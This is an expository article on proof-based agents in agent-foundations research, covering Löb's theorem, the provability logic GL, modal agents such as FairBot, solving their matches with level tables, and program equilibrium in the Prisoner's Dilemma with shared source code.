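# Toy theorem-proving agents as a research tool for studying self-referential reasoning in AI

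## Agents that act on proofs, and the logic behind them

A toy theorem-proving agent, more exactly called a proof-based agent, is a simplified model of a decision-maker that chooses actions based only on which statements it can prove in a fixed formal system. These statements may be about its surroundings, another agent or itself. Researchers in agent foundations, the branch of AI safety that studies idealised reasoners mathematically, use such agents to find out where reasoning about oneself works and where it fails.

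In a small example, a program called world() computes what happens to a door, and somewhere in its code it calls another program, agent(). If agent() returns 1, the door ends up open; if it returns 2, the door ends up shut. The goal is an open door, and agent() has the source code of both programs. It searches all proofs up to some maximum length for a proof of "if agent() returns 1, the door is open", and then does the same for 2. If it finds a proof, it returns the corresponding action. The search succeeds early because the first statement is easy to prove by replacing the call to agent() with 1 and running the rest of world(). The proof doesn't depend on how agent() chooses its action.

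Vladimir Slepnev described an agent of this kind in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, published on the forum LessWrong by 12 August 2010. His agent collects theorems of the form "if agent() returns A, then world() returns U", where U is a payoff. When the search ends, it returns the A paired with the largest U.

Proof is an attractive stand-in for reasoning because it is exact. A proof either exists or does not, so a theorem can settle what an agent will do. Proof can also refer to itself, which matters because an agent's own choice is part of the world it has to reason about. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced a primer by the mathematician Patrick LaVictoire, explains in these terms why researchers in the field value Martin Löb's 1955 theorem, which shows what happens "when an algorithm considers its own output as part of the universe". Critics object that capable AI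 systems do not reason by deduction alone, and the value of the models depends partly on how one answers that objection.

Early in this research programme, in another post from the summer of 2010, *AI cooperation in practice*, Slepnev offered a tentative proof about programs that read each other's code, and warned that he had been studying the subject for only four days. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, then took up the topic and held a workshop from 11 to 18 November 2012 with four participants: Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász of Google. MIRI (2013) announced eight more participants for the first part of a second workshop, from 3 to 24 April 2013. These meetings contributed to two lines of work. The first, on cooperation, includes *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's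 Dilemma* by Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), which MIRI's *Research Workshops* traces to the April meeting. The paper credits Slepnev with the first proof of its opening theorem. The second is about agents that build or rewrite agents. According to the announcement *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had begun this work, and it was refined at both workshops.

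The logic is much older than any of this, and most of the later results are short once one has it.

### Sentences, proofs and programs as numbers

A formal system has a precise language, a set of axioms, and rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. A computer can check whether a list is a proof. Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard formal system for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its axioms state the basic properties of zero, "plus one", addition and multiplication, and allow proof by induction.

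The language of PA can only describe numbers, so to state anything in it about programs or proofs, we first have to encode them as numbers, as Kurt Gödel did in 1931. A sentence is a string of symbols, so we can give each symbol a two-digit code and write the codes in order. If "0" has the code 11 and "=" has the code 12, "0=0" becomes 111211. Logicians call this the sentence's Gödel number. Any scheme works if a computer can do the encoding and decoding. Programs are also strings, and a proof is a string of sentences, so they get numbers in the same way.

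Facts about strings now become facts about numbers. Take the relation "n is the code of a PA proof of the sentence with code m". Since a computer can check it, PA has a formula that tracks it case by case. Wolfgang Schwarz spells out what that means in *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of his logic textbook: when the relation holds between two numbers, PA proves that it holds, and when it fails, PA proves that it fails. Put "there is some n such that" in front of this formula, fill in the code of a sentence φ for m, and the result is a sentence of arithmetic to the effect that φ has a proof. The usual abbreviation is □φ. (The notation misleads a little, since □φ contains the code number of φ and not φ itself.)

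The claim that a given program halts with a given output can also be written as a sentence of arithmetic. If the program halts with that output, PA proves the sentence, with a proof that traces the run step by step.

It is easier to show that a sentence is provable than to show that it isn't, and this asymmetry will come up repeatedly. If φ has a proof, someone can establish □φ by producing the proof and checking it. But if φ has no proof, checking individual candidates will never establish that, because there are infinitely many of them.

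### Programs and sentences that refer to themselves

An agent that reasons about its own output needs its own source code. It can get this by quining, a technique named after the philosopher W. V. Quine. The program has two parts: a string s that holds the text of the whole program except for a gap where s belongs, and an instruction to insert s, in quotation marks, into the gap. The gap is needed because pasting the whole source into itself would make the program longer each time. Following the instruction produces the complete text of the program, which the program can then use in any way, including to search for proofs about it. Kleene's recursion theorem states the general result that any program can be written as if it already had its own source code.

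The counterpart for sentences is the diagonal lemma. For every formula B(x) with one free variable there is a sentence G such that PA proves

G ↔ B(code of G).

The construction uses the same trick. Given a formula A(x), one can substitute the formula's own code for x. Let diag be the function that takes the code of A(x) to the code of the resulting sentence. This function is computable, so PA can express it. Now let d be the code of the formula B(diag(x)), and let G be B(diag(d)). G is the result of substituting d for x in B(diag(x)), so diag(d) is the code of G, and PA proves by calculation that G is equivalent to B applied to G's code. There is no vicious circle because G contains a recipe for computing its own code number rather than the number itself. Barasz and colleagues, like much of the field, use "quining" loosely for both techniques.

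Choosing "x is not provable" for B gives the self-referential sentence used to prove Gödel's theorems, and choosing "if x is provable, then φ" gives the one used to prove Löb's.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

A formal system is sound if everything it proves is true. In *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*, Yudkowsky (2020) presents our confidence in PA as a generalisation from experience, because what PA proves has so far always turned out true. Almost every result about proof-based agents assumes that PA is sound. The person analysing the agent makes this assumption, which doesn't mean the agent itself can use it.

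That is why it pays to keep three claims apart.

- φ is true. This is a claim about numbers (or, through the coding, about programs).
- PA proves φ. This is a claim about PA, which we make from outside it: there is a finite proof that ends in φ.
- PA proves □φ. Here PA proves a sentence about its own proofs, namely that one of them ends in φ.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, stresses the difference between the last two. One is our assertion that a proof exists, while the other concerns a sentence that can be a line in a PA proof. If PA proves φ, then it also proves □φ, because it can verify the proof. Inferring "PA proves φ" from "PA proves □φ" requires soundness, which ensures that □φ is true, meaning that a proof of φ exists. Soundness also lets us infer "φ is true" from "PA proves φ", but a true sentence is not always provable in PA.

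PA does not prove every sentence of the form □φ → φ ("if φ has a proof, then φ"), even though all of them are true if PA is sound.

### The provability conditions and Gödel's second theorem

The arguments from here on rely almost entirely on three facts about the box. Logicians call them the Hilbert–Bernays–Löb conditions because David Hilbert and Paul Bernays formulated them in 1939 and Löb later simplified them.

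- P1: if PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ.
- P2: PA proves □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ).
- P3: PA proves □φ → □□φ.

P1 holds because PA can check any particular proof. P2 holds because a proof of φ → χ followed by a proof of φ becomes a proof of χ once χ is added as the last line. P3 is P1 turned into a theorem of PA. Schwarz estimates that proving P3 takes about a dozen tedious pages and refers readers elsewhere for the proof.

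The symbol ⊥ stands for a refutable sentence, such as 0=1. PA is consistent if it does not prove ⊥, so the sentence ¬□⊥ expresses its consistency. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that if PA is consistent, it does not prove ¬□⊥.

The proof uses a sentence G, given by the diagonal lemma, for which PA proves G ↔ ¬□G. If PA proved G, it would prove □G by P1 and ¬□G by the equivalence, so it would be inconsistent. Hence if PA is consistent, it does not prove G. P1 to P3 let us carry out this argument inside PA, which gives the theorem ¬□⊥ → ¬□G. If PA proved ¬□⊥, it would therefore prove ¬□G, and hence G, so it would be inconsistent.

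Schwarz points out that a system's proof of its own consistency would be worth little anyway, since an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency. The theorem matters more for its implication that if a strong system cannot prove itself consistent, a weaker one cannot prove the strong one consistent either. The theorem also shows that consistency is much weaker than soundness. Since PA does not prove its own consistency, adding the false axiom □⊥ ("PA is inconsistent") to PA produces a system that is consistent but proves a falsehood.

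People are easily confused by this, as the discussion under *AI cooperation in practice* shows. Program A searches all proofs up to some enormous length for a proof that A and B return the same value. It returns 1 if it finds one and 0 if not. Program B always returns 0. If A returned 1, it would have found a proof that the two outputs are equal when they are not, and a sound system has no such proof. So A returns 0, which makes the outputs equal. A reader objected, in effect, that this argument for their equality is short, and asked why A doesn't find it and return 1.

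According to the thread, the argument relies on A's proof checker being correct, which A cannot assume or prove. PA instead proves that A returns 0 by tracing every step of the failed search, and that proof is longer than the limit on A's search.

### Löb's theorem

In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability, H ↔ □H. If H is provable, it is true; if it is unprovable, it is false. Neither option leads to a contradiction, so it is hard to see what could decide the matter. Löb settled it in 1955 with a more general result:

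If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

Since PA proves □H → H, it proves H.

The proof resembles a paradox named after Haskell Curry. Let C be the sentence "if C is true, then 2+2=5". Assume that C is true. Then, as C states, if C is true, 2+2=5. Since we assumed that C is true, 2+2=5. We have now shown that if C is true, then 2+2=5. This is what C states, so C is true, and therefore 2+2=5. This paradox does not arise in arithmetic because the language of arithmetic has no formula for "true". It does have a formula for "provable", and the argument is no longer a paradox when "provable" replaces "true".

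Let ψ be a sentence equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ", and suppose that PA proves □φ → φ. PA then proves each of the following lines.

| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ) | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | ψ → (□ψ → φ) | half of line 1 |
| 3 | □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)) | line 2, P1 |
| 4 | □ψ → □(□ψ → φ) | line 3, P2 |
| 5 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ) | line 4, P2 |
| 6 | □ψ → □□ψ | P3 |
| 7 | □ψ → □φ | lines 5 and 6 |
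| 8 | □φ → φ | the supposition |
| 9 | □ψ → φ | lines 7 and 8 |
| 10 | ψ | lines 1 and 9 |
| 11 | □ψ | line 10, P1 |
| 12 | φ | lines 9 and 11 |

Lines 1 to 7 don't use the supposition. They show that, for any φ, a proof of ψ would yield a proof of φ. Line 8 uses the supposition to get from "φ is provable" to φ. Line 9 is then the right-hand side of line 1, so PA proves ψ, and the last two lines derive φ.

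Gödel's second theorem is the special case where φ is ⊥. The sentence ¬□⊥ means the same as □⊥ → ⊥, so if PA proved it, PA would prove ⊥.

The theorem is surprising because □φ → φ looks harmless. Take Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Most mathematicians would agree that *if* PA proves the conjecture, then it is true, even with no idea how to prove it. By Löb's theorem, PA proves this conditional only if it proves the conjecture itself. In general, PA proves "if φ has a proof, then φ" exactly when it proves φ, and the conditional then follows trivially.

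Because of Löb's theorem, an agent that reasons in PA cannot assume that whatever PA proves is true, which causes the difficulty for agents that must trust a successor. But the theorem also makes it possible to prove statements that seem circular, as in Slepnev's easier puzzle. A program searches for a proof that it returns 1. If it finds one, it returns 1, and if the search fails, it returns 0. Both outcomes seem to fit this description. But PA can prove from the source code that if there is a proof that the program returns 1, then the program returns 1 (ignoring the limit on proof length). That is the hypothesis of Löb's theorem, so PA proves that the program returns 1, the search finds the proof, and the program returns 1. FairBot, the agent that cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent cooperates, cooperates with a copy of itself for the same reason.

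With a length limit, one has to track the length of each proof. Slepnev, writing as Cousin it, did this on the LessWrong wiki for a program that looks first for a proof that it returns 1, then for 2, then for 3. He reran the twelve steps with an increasing series of bounds, all below the program's limit, and concluded that the program returns 1. The search order matters because PA can prove that a proof of "returns 1" would make the program return 1, since no check comes before that one. It cannot prove the same about 2 without first ruling out a proof of "returns 1". In the discussion of the original post, he guessed that the required proof would have a length of about 10,000, which would mean searching some 2 to the power of 10,000 candidates.

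### GL, the logic of provability

The proof of Löb's theorem never looks inside the box. After the first line it uses only P1 to P3 and ordinary propositional reasoning, which suggests leaving arithmetic aside and treating □ as a symbol with rules of its own. Provability logic does so. Its standard system, GL (for Gödel and Löb), has these axioms:

- all tautologies of propositional logic;
- □(p → q) → (□p → □q);
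- □(□p → p) → □p.

Its two rules let us infer q from p and p → q, and □p from p when p is a theorem. The last axiom is Löb's theorem in a form that PA proves about itself. The counterpart of P3, □p → □□p, doesn't need to be an axiom because it follows from the axioms and rules already given.

We can turn a formula of GL into a sentence of arithmetic by replacing its letters with arithmetic sentences and reading □ as provability in PA. Every theorem of GL then becomes a theorem of PA. In 1976 Robert Solovay proved the converse, that if PA proves every sentence we can get from a formula this way, the formula is a theorem of GL. So GL captures exactly the general laws of provability in PA. If a question about agents can be phrased in GL's language, we can study it without handling Gödel numbers.

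A system that assumes its own proofs are correct is inconsistent, so □p → p is not on the list. If it were added, □⊥ → ⊥ would be a theorem, and so would □(□⊥ → ⊥). Löb's axiom would then give □⊥, and ⊥ would follow from □⊥ by the new axiom.

GL also gives a cleaner analysis of program A, which looks for a proof that its output matches that of a program that always returns 0. Without the length limit, and writing N for "A returns 1", N holds exactly when there is a proof that A returns 0, that is, N ↔ □¬N. Suppose □¬N. By P3 we also have □□¬N, and since □¬N provably implies N, this gives □N. Together, □N and □¬N give □⊥. In the other direction, □⊥ implies that everything is provable, including ¬N. So N ↔ □⊥. PA therefore proves that "A returns 1" is equivalent to "PA is inconsistent". If PA is sound, both statements are false, but PA does not refute either of them.

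### Stronger systems: PA+1, PA+2 and so on

If we trust PA, we can easily conclude that the idealised A returns 0. We can also give an agent the premise that PA lacks, which is that PA is consistent. Let PA+1 be PA with this premise, ¬□⊥, as an additional axiom. PA+1 refutes N in one step. By Gödel's theorem again, PA+1 does not prove its own consistency, so we define PA+(n+1) as PA+n with the additional axiom that PA+n is consistent.

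The box for PA is enough to express all of this. PA+1 is inconsistent exactly when PA proves □⊥, so the new axiom of PA+2 is ¬□□⊥, and each further level adds another box. "PA+1 proves φ" becomes □(¬□⊥ → φ), which is an ordinary formula of GL. If PA is sound, every level is sound, because each new axiom only states the true fact that the level below is consistent.

The higher levels can prove that a search for a proof will fail. If PA refutes φ, then PA+1 proves ¬□φ, because a proof of φ would make PA inconsistent and PA+1 has an axiom stating that PA is consistent. PA itself does not prove ¬□φ, even when φ is 0=1. Barasz and colleagues give the example of DefectBot, the program that always defects. PA proves that DefectBot defects, but PA+1 is needed to prove that PA has no proof of DefectBot cooperating, and therefore that an agent waiting for such a proof will never act on one.

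## How to write a proof-based agent as a formula and compute what it does

A proof-based agent decides by searching for proofs, and GL contains the general laws about what has a proof. For many agents, we can therefore replace the program with a formula of GL and calculate what the agent will do without running anything. The procedure has five steps:

1. Write the agent in pseudocode.
2. Replace each search for a proof with a box.
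3. Write one equation for each agent in the encounter.
4. Solve the equations.
5. Read off the actions.

Barasz and colleagues worked this out for two programs that read each other's source code and then each return C (cooperate) or D (defect). The calculation doesn't use payoffs, which only matter when we judge the result.

### From pseudocode to equations

FairBot cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it. In pseudocode, with X as the opponent:

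```
FairBot(X):
    if PA proves "X(FairBot) = C":
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

FairBot uses quining to include its own code in the quoted statement. Its proof search has no length limit, so if no proof exists, the search runs forever and FairBot never reaches its last line.

Barasz and colleagues treat agents as formulas of arithmetic instead of programs. An agent X is a formula with one free variable, and X(Y) is the sentence formed by replacing that variable with the Gödel number of Y. X cooperates with Y if X(Y) is true and defects if it is false. They admit that replacing programs with formulas is a "bait-and-switch", but defend it on the grounds that Löb's theorem also has versions for proofs of limited length.

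With X(Y) now short for "X cooperates with Y", the pseudocode turns into

FairBot(X) ↔ □X(FairBot).

The "if" branch gives one direction of the equivalence and the "else" branch gives the other. The equivalence only restates FairBot's definition, so PA proves it for every opponent X.

For a particular match, we write down both agents' equations. Let p mean that the first agent cooperates and q that the second one does. If FairBot is the first agent, its equation is always p ↔ □q, and the other equation depends on the opponent:

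- against DefectBot, q ↔ ⊥;
- against CooperateBot, q ↔ ⊤, where ⊤ is some provable sentence such as 0=0;
- against a FairBot that someone else has written, q ↔ □p.

When FairBot plays an exact copy of itself, p and q are the same sentence, so a single equation remains:

p ↔ □p.

This is Henkin's sentence, which PA proves by Löb's theorem, so FairBot cooperates with its copy.

If the two FairBots have different code, p and q are different sentences and we need one more step. The equations give □q → p and □p → q. A proof of "p and q" would contain a proof of each, and so make both true. So PA proves that if "p and q" is provable, then p and q both hold, and Löb's theorem gives us both. The proof is short, but we had to find the right sentence to apply the theorem to. This gets harder with more complicated agents, so a mechanical method would be better.

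### Modal agents

The method works for agents whose behaviour can be written as a fully modalized formula of GL, which is one where every letter is inside a box. For example, □p → □¬q is fully modalized, but p → □q is not because its p is outside the box.

An agent X is a modal agent of rank k if there are a fully modalized formula φ and modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ, all of rank lower than k, such that for every agent Z, PA proves

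X(Z) ↔ φ(Z(X), Z(Y₁), …, Z(Yₙ)).

What X does depends only on what can be proved about how its opponent acts towards X and towards a fixed list of simpler agents. If X has rank 0, the list is empty. FairBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot have rank 0, with the formulas □p, ⊤ and ⊥ respectively. PrudentBot also requires a proof about what its opponent does against DefectBot, so we can give it rank 1.

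The limit on rank prevents an infinite regress in which the definition of one agent refers to a second agent whose definition refers back to the first. Barasz and colleagues compare it to Bertrand Russell's theory of types, which blocks paradoxes about sets in a similar way. Arbital's *Modal combat*, an online explanation of the same material, instead uses "rank" for the greatest number of nested boxes in an agent's formula.

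### Why there is exactly one solution

Without boxes, the equations for a pair of agents can have no solution or more than one. A copycat does whatever its opponent does, and a contrarian does the opposite. When they meet, the equations are p ↔ q and q ↔ ¬p, which have no solution. When two copycats meet, the equations are p ↔ q and q ↔ p, which allow both mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

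Two theorems about GL rule out both problems for modal agents.

The fixed-point theorem says that a solution exists. Suppose every p in the formula φ(p, q₁, …, qₙ) is inside a box. Then there is a formula ψ(q₁, …, qₙ), which does not contain p, such that GL proves

ψ ↔ φ(ψ, q₁, …, qₙ).

We can replace a self-referential equation with a formula that doesn't refer to itself. For example, Gödel's sentence satisfies p ↔ ¬□p, and the solution is ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent.

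The uniqueness theorem is that any two solutions are provably equivalent. Barasz and colleagues take both theorems from Per Lindström's 1996 introduction to provability logic. *A primer on provability logic*, a post that collects the background for this work, states both theorems for systems of several equations and adds that a computer program can find the solutions.

Uniqueness also holds for sentences of arithmetic, so we can apply a calculation in GL to the agents. The arithmetic sentence "X cooperates with Y" satisfies the equation for the match because of how we defined X and Y. The formula we get by solving that equation also satisfies it, so PA proves that the two are equivalent. Two modal agents' actions against each other therefore depend only on their formulas. Rewriting FairBot in another programming language or changing the Gödel numbering would not change the outcome of any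 match between modal agents.

The equation for a higher-rank agent also includes side matches, such as its opponent's match against DefectBot. We solve these first. They may have side matches of their own, but the ranks get lower each time, so we eventually reach matches that have none.

### Solving the equations on a chain of levels

We can solve the equations without writing any proofs in GL, by filling in a table. Its rows are levels, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each level every sentence is either true or false, according to these rules:

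- ⊤ is true and ⊥ is false at every level.
- "Not", "and", "or" and "if … then" work within a level as they do in ordinary logic.
- □φ is true at a level if φ is true at every lower level.

There are no levels below 0, so every sentence that starts with a box is true at level 0, even □⊥.

This is a simple case of Kripke semantics, where the levels are "possible worlds". In general the worlds can branch, but a single chain is enough for a match between two given modal agents. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a tutorial post, compares the technique to using truth tables in ordinary logic.

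The rules also show why the solution is unique. Every letter in a modal agent's equation is inside a box, so the agent's value at any level depends only on values at lower levels. Level 0 determines level 1, levels 0 and 1 determine level 2, and so on.

Here is FairBot against itself, with the equation p ↔ □p:

| Level | □p | p (FairBot cooperates) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | true, since there are no lower levels | true |
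| 1 | true, since p is true at 0 | true |
| 2 | true, since p is true at 0 and 1 | true |
| 3 and above | true | true |

So p is true at every level, and FairBot cooperates. We can also show this by contradiction. If p were false at some level, □p would be false there too, so p would have to be false at a lower level, and so on down. But this has to stop at level 0, where □p cannot be false.

Against DefectBot, the equations are p ↔ □q and q ↔ ⊥:

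| Level | q (DefectBot cooperates) | □q | p (FairBot cooperates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | true, since there are no lower levels | true |
| 1 | false | false, since q is false at 0 | false |
| 2 | false | false | false |
| 3 and above | false | false | false |

Now p is true at level 0 and false from level 1 on. A sentence's truth value is the value it settles on, so p is false and FairBot defects.

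The computation can stop once no boxed sentence changes its value from one level to the next, because nothing will change after that. A boxed sentence that becomes false stays false at all higher levels, since the level that made it false remains below them. So a table with k different boxed sentences settles by level k at the latest.

### What level 0 stands for

FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at level 0 because that level stands for a situation in which PA is inconsistent. An inconsistent system proves everything, including "DefectBot cooperates with FairBot", so FairBot would find that proof and cooperate.

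Substituting ⊥ for q in FairBot's equation gives p ↔ □⊥, so FairBot cooperates with an opponent that always defects if and only if PA is inconsistent. We don't believe PA is inconsistent, but proving that FairBot defects amounts to proving that PA is consistent, which PA+1 can do and PA can't.

Logicians make level 0 concrete with nonstandard models, structures that satisfy all the axioms of PA but contain elements besides 0, 1, 2 and so on. In some of these models, one of the extra elements satisfies PA's formula for "x is the code of a proof of 0=1".

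The higher levels have similar meanings. At level 1, PA is consistent but PA+1 is not, and at level 2, PA+1 is consistent but PA+2 is not. If PA is sound, all of these systems are consistent, so no level of the chain matches the real situation. We therefore look at the value a sentence keeps as the levels go up.

We can turn this into a proof that the settled value is the right one. The sentence □⊥ is true only at level 0, □□⊥ only at levels 0 and 1, and ⊥ with N boxes only at the N levels below level N. If a sentence φ in one of our tables is true from level N on, then the conditional "if ⊥ with N boxes is false, then φ" is true at every level. GL proves every formula without letters that is true at every level of the chain, so PA proves this conditional. PA+N adds to PA the axiom that ⊥ with N boxes is false, so PA+N proves φ, and if PA is sound, φ is true. When φ is false from level N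 on, the same argument applies to ¬φ.

The level at which a sentence settles in the table also shows how much we have to assume to prove the outcome. FairBot's cooperation with itself settles at level 0, so PA is enough to prove it. Its defection against DefectBot settles at level 1 and needs PA+1.

This is easy to miss, even for people who know the logic. In a comment under *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, the person who wrote the tutorial recalls not having thought to try the match against DefectBot, then being surprised that the proof of defection needed a consistency assumption.

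### Using the method on other agents

The method also works with two unknowns. Suppose FairBot plays an opponent that cooperates unless it can prove that FairBot defects. If p means that FairBot cooperates and q means that its opponent cooperates, the equations are p ↔ □q and q ↔ ¬□¬p. At level 0, both boxed sentences are true, so p is true and q is false. At level 1, □q is false because q was false at level 0, and □¬p is false because p was true at level 0. So p is now false and q is true. Both boxed sentences stay false at every higher level, so p and q don't change again. FairBot therefore defects and its opponent cooperates.

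FairBot misses a chance for mutual cooperation here. Its opponent cooperates, but PA can't prove this, because q is false at level 0.

Tables can also show that two agents are the same in disguise. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* describes a variant of FairBot that cooperates if it can prove "if it is provable that I cooperate, then my opponent cooperates". Its equation is

p ↔ □(□p → q).

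The agent's own action p now appears on the right-hand side, which our definition of a modal agent does not allow. Barasz and colleagues prove that this makes no practical difference because the fixed-point theorem lets us eliminate p. We can see the result by considering an arbitrary level n.

If q is true at every level below n, the conditional □p → q is true at all of them, so p is true at n. If q is false somewhere below n, let m be the lowest such level. Since q is true at every level below m, p is also true at each of those levels by the first case, so □p is true at m. But q is false at m, so the conditional is false at m and p is false at n.

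In both cases p has the same value as □q, so the variant is FairBot. *Is there only one FairBot?* reports this equivalence for a cooperation condition due to James Payor. It also raises the possibility that every rank-0 modal agent that cooperates with itself and is unexploitable (never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it) is FairBot.

The answer is no, as a small change to FairBot shows. The modified FairBot searches for proofs in PA+1 instead of PA, so its formula is □(¬□⊥ → p), which still has rank 0. If PA is sound then so is PA+1, so the modified FairBot never cooperates with a defector, and a table shows that it cooperates with itself. The two versions act differently against an agent that cooperates with everyone if PA is consistent and otherwise defects. That opponent's value is false at level 0 and true at every later level. The ordinary FairBot defects because PA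 can't prove that the opponent will cooperate. PA+1 can prove it, so the modified FairBot cooperates.

### What the method leaves out

Agents that look at their opponent's code instead of its behaviour are not modal. The standard example is CliqueBot, which cooperates if its opponent's source code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. J. V. Howard, R. Preston McAfee and Moshe Tennenholtz each described such a program before anyone studied modal agents.

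CliqueBot isn't modal. A modal agent's formula takes in only what its opponents do, so the agent must treat two opponents alike if they always act alike. Consider a second program that, like CliqueBot, checks whether its opponent's code is CliqueBot's, but has an extra line that does nothing. It does exactly what CliqueBot does against every opponent, yet CliqueBot cooperates with itself and defects against the second program because of the extra line.

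The language of GL also has no quantifiers, so a formula can refer to particular agents but not to all agents at once. Barasz and colleagues give the example of an agent that cooperates if some formal system proves that its opponent cooperates with it and is unexploitable. Whether an agent is unexploitable depends on its matches against every possible opponent, but a modal agent's formula can only mention a fixed list of agents. Barasz and colleagues leave open whether there are manageable ways to study agents that use quantifiers as well as boxes.

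These formulas can't express probability either. A sentence is either true or false at each level, so no formula can describe an agent that cooperates if its opponent is 90 per cent likely to cooperate, or one that flips a coin. Barasz and colleagues expect that allowing mixed strategies would also bring in all the complications of bargaining.

The most serious omission is probably proof length. □φ means that there is a proof of φ, even one too long for any computer to find. A FairBot that stops searching too early will defect against its own copy, although our table has it cooperating. Results about agents with no limit on proof length also do not automatically carry over to agents with one. We solved FairBot's match against the opponent that cooperates unless it can prove that FairBot defects in a few lines. With limits on proof length, the same match was an open problem until Duclaux,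 Formenti and colleagues solved it for one particular proof system in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026). They found the same outcome by a different argument.

### Software

Bárász and Herreshoff wrote a program that computes what two modal agents do against each other, and their team used it to check the results in its 2014 paper. *A primer on provability logic* says the program was efficient enough for this, even though deciding whether GL proves a given formula is PSPACE-complete, so no known algorithm is fast for all formulas. The difficulty comes from formulas with free letters, because one has to consider every way of assigning truth values to the letters at different worlds. In a match between two given agents, the equations determine every letter, so one can fill in the table until the values stop changing.

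An evaluator like this gives an answer, but we have to trust that its code is correct. With a proof assistant such as Lean 4, by contrast, people or, increasingly, language models write a proof in Lean's language, and a small core program called the kernel checks every step.

ModalAgents, a 2026 Lean library by A. M. Berns, formalises the modal agents of the 2014 paper in this way. According to Duclaux and colleagues, it has no evaluator and treats provability as unbounded, so it has no proof lengths. Two Lean projects now cover agents with limited searches, one by Duclaux and colleagues and the other from *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* includes nine programs and machine-checked proofs of what they do against each other.

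Parts of the underlying logic are also available in Lean. *Craig Interpolation for GL via Coalgebraic Proofs in Lean 4* covers the fixed-point theorem, and the library *Foundation* contains Gödel's incompleteness theorems and a section on provability logic. Someone studying a new modal agent can therefore work out its matches in a table and then prove the results in Lean without formalising arithmetic from scratch.

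## Testing agents against each other: the Prisoner's Dilemma with shared source code

A table of levels shows what two agents do to each other, but not whether they do well. To judge that we need payoffs, and the standard test is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Typical payoffs are as follows, with the first player's number first:

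| | Second player: C | Second player: D |
|---|---|---|
| First player: C | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First player: D | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) gives the example of two programmers who each decide whether to let the public use their disk space. Each would rather both share than neither, but is best off if only the other shares.

Defecting scores one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices where neither player can do better by changing only their own. Each player then gets 1 point, although both would get 2 if they both cooperated.

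In the 1960s Anatol Rapoport argued that two rational players who know each other to be rational should be able to cooperate. As J. V. Howard later explained, they will reach the same decision, like two good students given the same sum, so they are choosing between 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 point each if both defect. Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality. The idea is controversial, partly because the players have no way to check that they reason alike, but programs can check this if they can read each other's source code.

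### Program equilibrium

Suppose each player, instead of choosing C or D directly, submits a program that receives the other program's source code and then returns C or D. Tennenholtz calls a pair of programs a program equilibrium if it is a Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning that neither player could get a higher payoff by submitting a different program while the other player's program stays the same. In *Program equilibrium*, van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) credit Howard with the concept and Tennenholtz with formalising it.

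Tennenholtz proved that cooperation is possible in this game by using CliqueBot, a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. If both players submit CliqueBot, they get 2 points each. If one player submits anything else, the other player's CliqueBot defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1 point.

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, though. Duclaux and colleagues note that two DefectBots form a program equilibrium, since nobody can get more than 1 point against DefectBot. There are many others. A player's threat point is the payoff they can secure even when everyone else tries to keep it low, which is 1 in our game. Tennenholtz showed that program equilibria can produce any combination of payoffs that the players could reach by some choice of actions, including randomised ones, as long as everyone gets at least their threat point. They can do this by all submitting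 the same program, which plays the agreed actions if the codes match and otherwise punishes the player whose code is different. For example, in one equilibrium, one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60 per cent of the time, for average payoffs of 1.2 and 2.4 respectively.

So forming an equilibrium does little to recommend a pair of programs. Most later work has looked for programs that are also robust, meaning that they cooperate without prior agreement on the exact code.

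CliqueBot isn't robust, because an added line that does nothing is enough to make it defect. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) calls the equilibrium highly fragile for this reason. Caspar Oesterheld, who studies program equilibrium at Carnegie Mellon University, said in episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026) that an extra space would also make it defect. So would writing the test the other way round, as "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". Two people who write their programs independently are unlikely to write identical code.

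One could give CliqueBot a list of approved programs, but Barasz and colleagues object that someone would then have to do all the reasoning in advance, outside the program. A program that checks its opponent's text more loosely can be deceived. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament where programs looked for particular words in their opponent's code. He thinks the winner contained those words and defected anyway. He also told Filan that robustness is still an intuitive notion that no one has built into a formal solution concept.

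### Cooperation between two different FairBots

FairBot is robust in this sense because, by Löb's theorem, two FairBots cooperate even if their code differs. Barasz and colleagues call cooperation between exact copies a "tidy logical accident" and think the proof for different code shows the mechanics better. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates with the first".

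| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □B → A, and □A → B | the definitions of the two programs |
| 2 | (□A and □B) → (A and B) | line 1 |
| 3 | □(A and B) → (□A and □B) | a proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each |
| 4 | □(A and B) → (A and B) | lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | A and B | line 4, Löb's theorem |

Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs cooperate.

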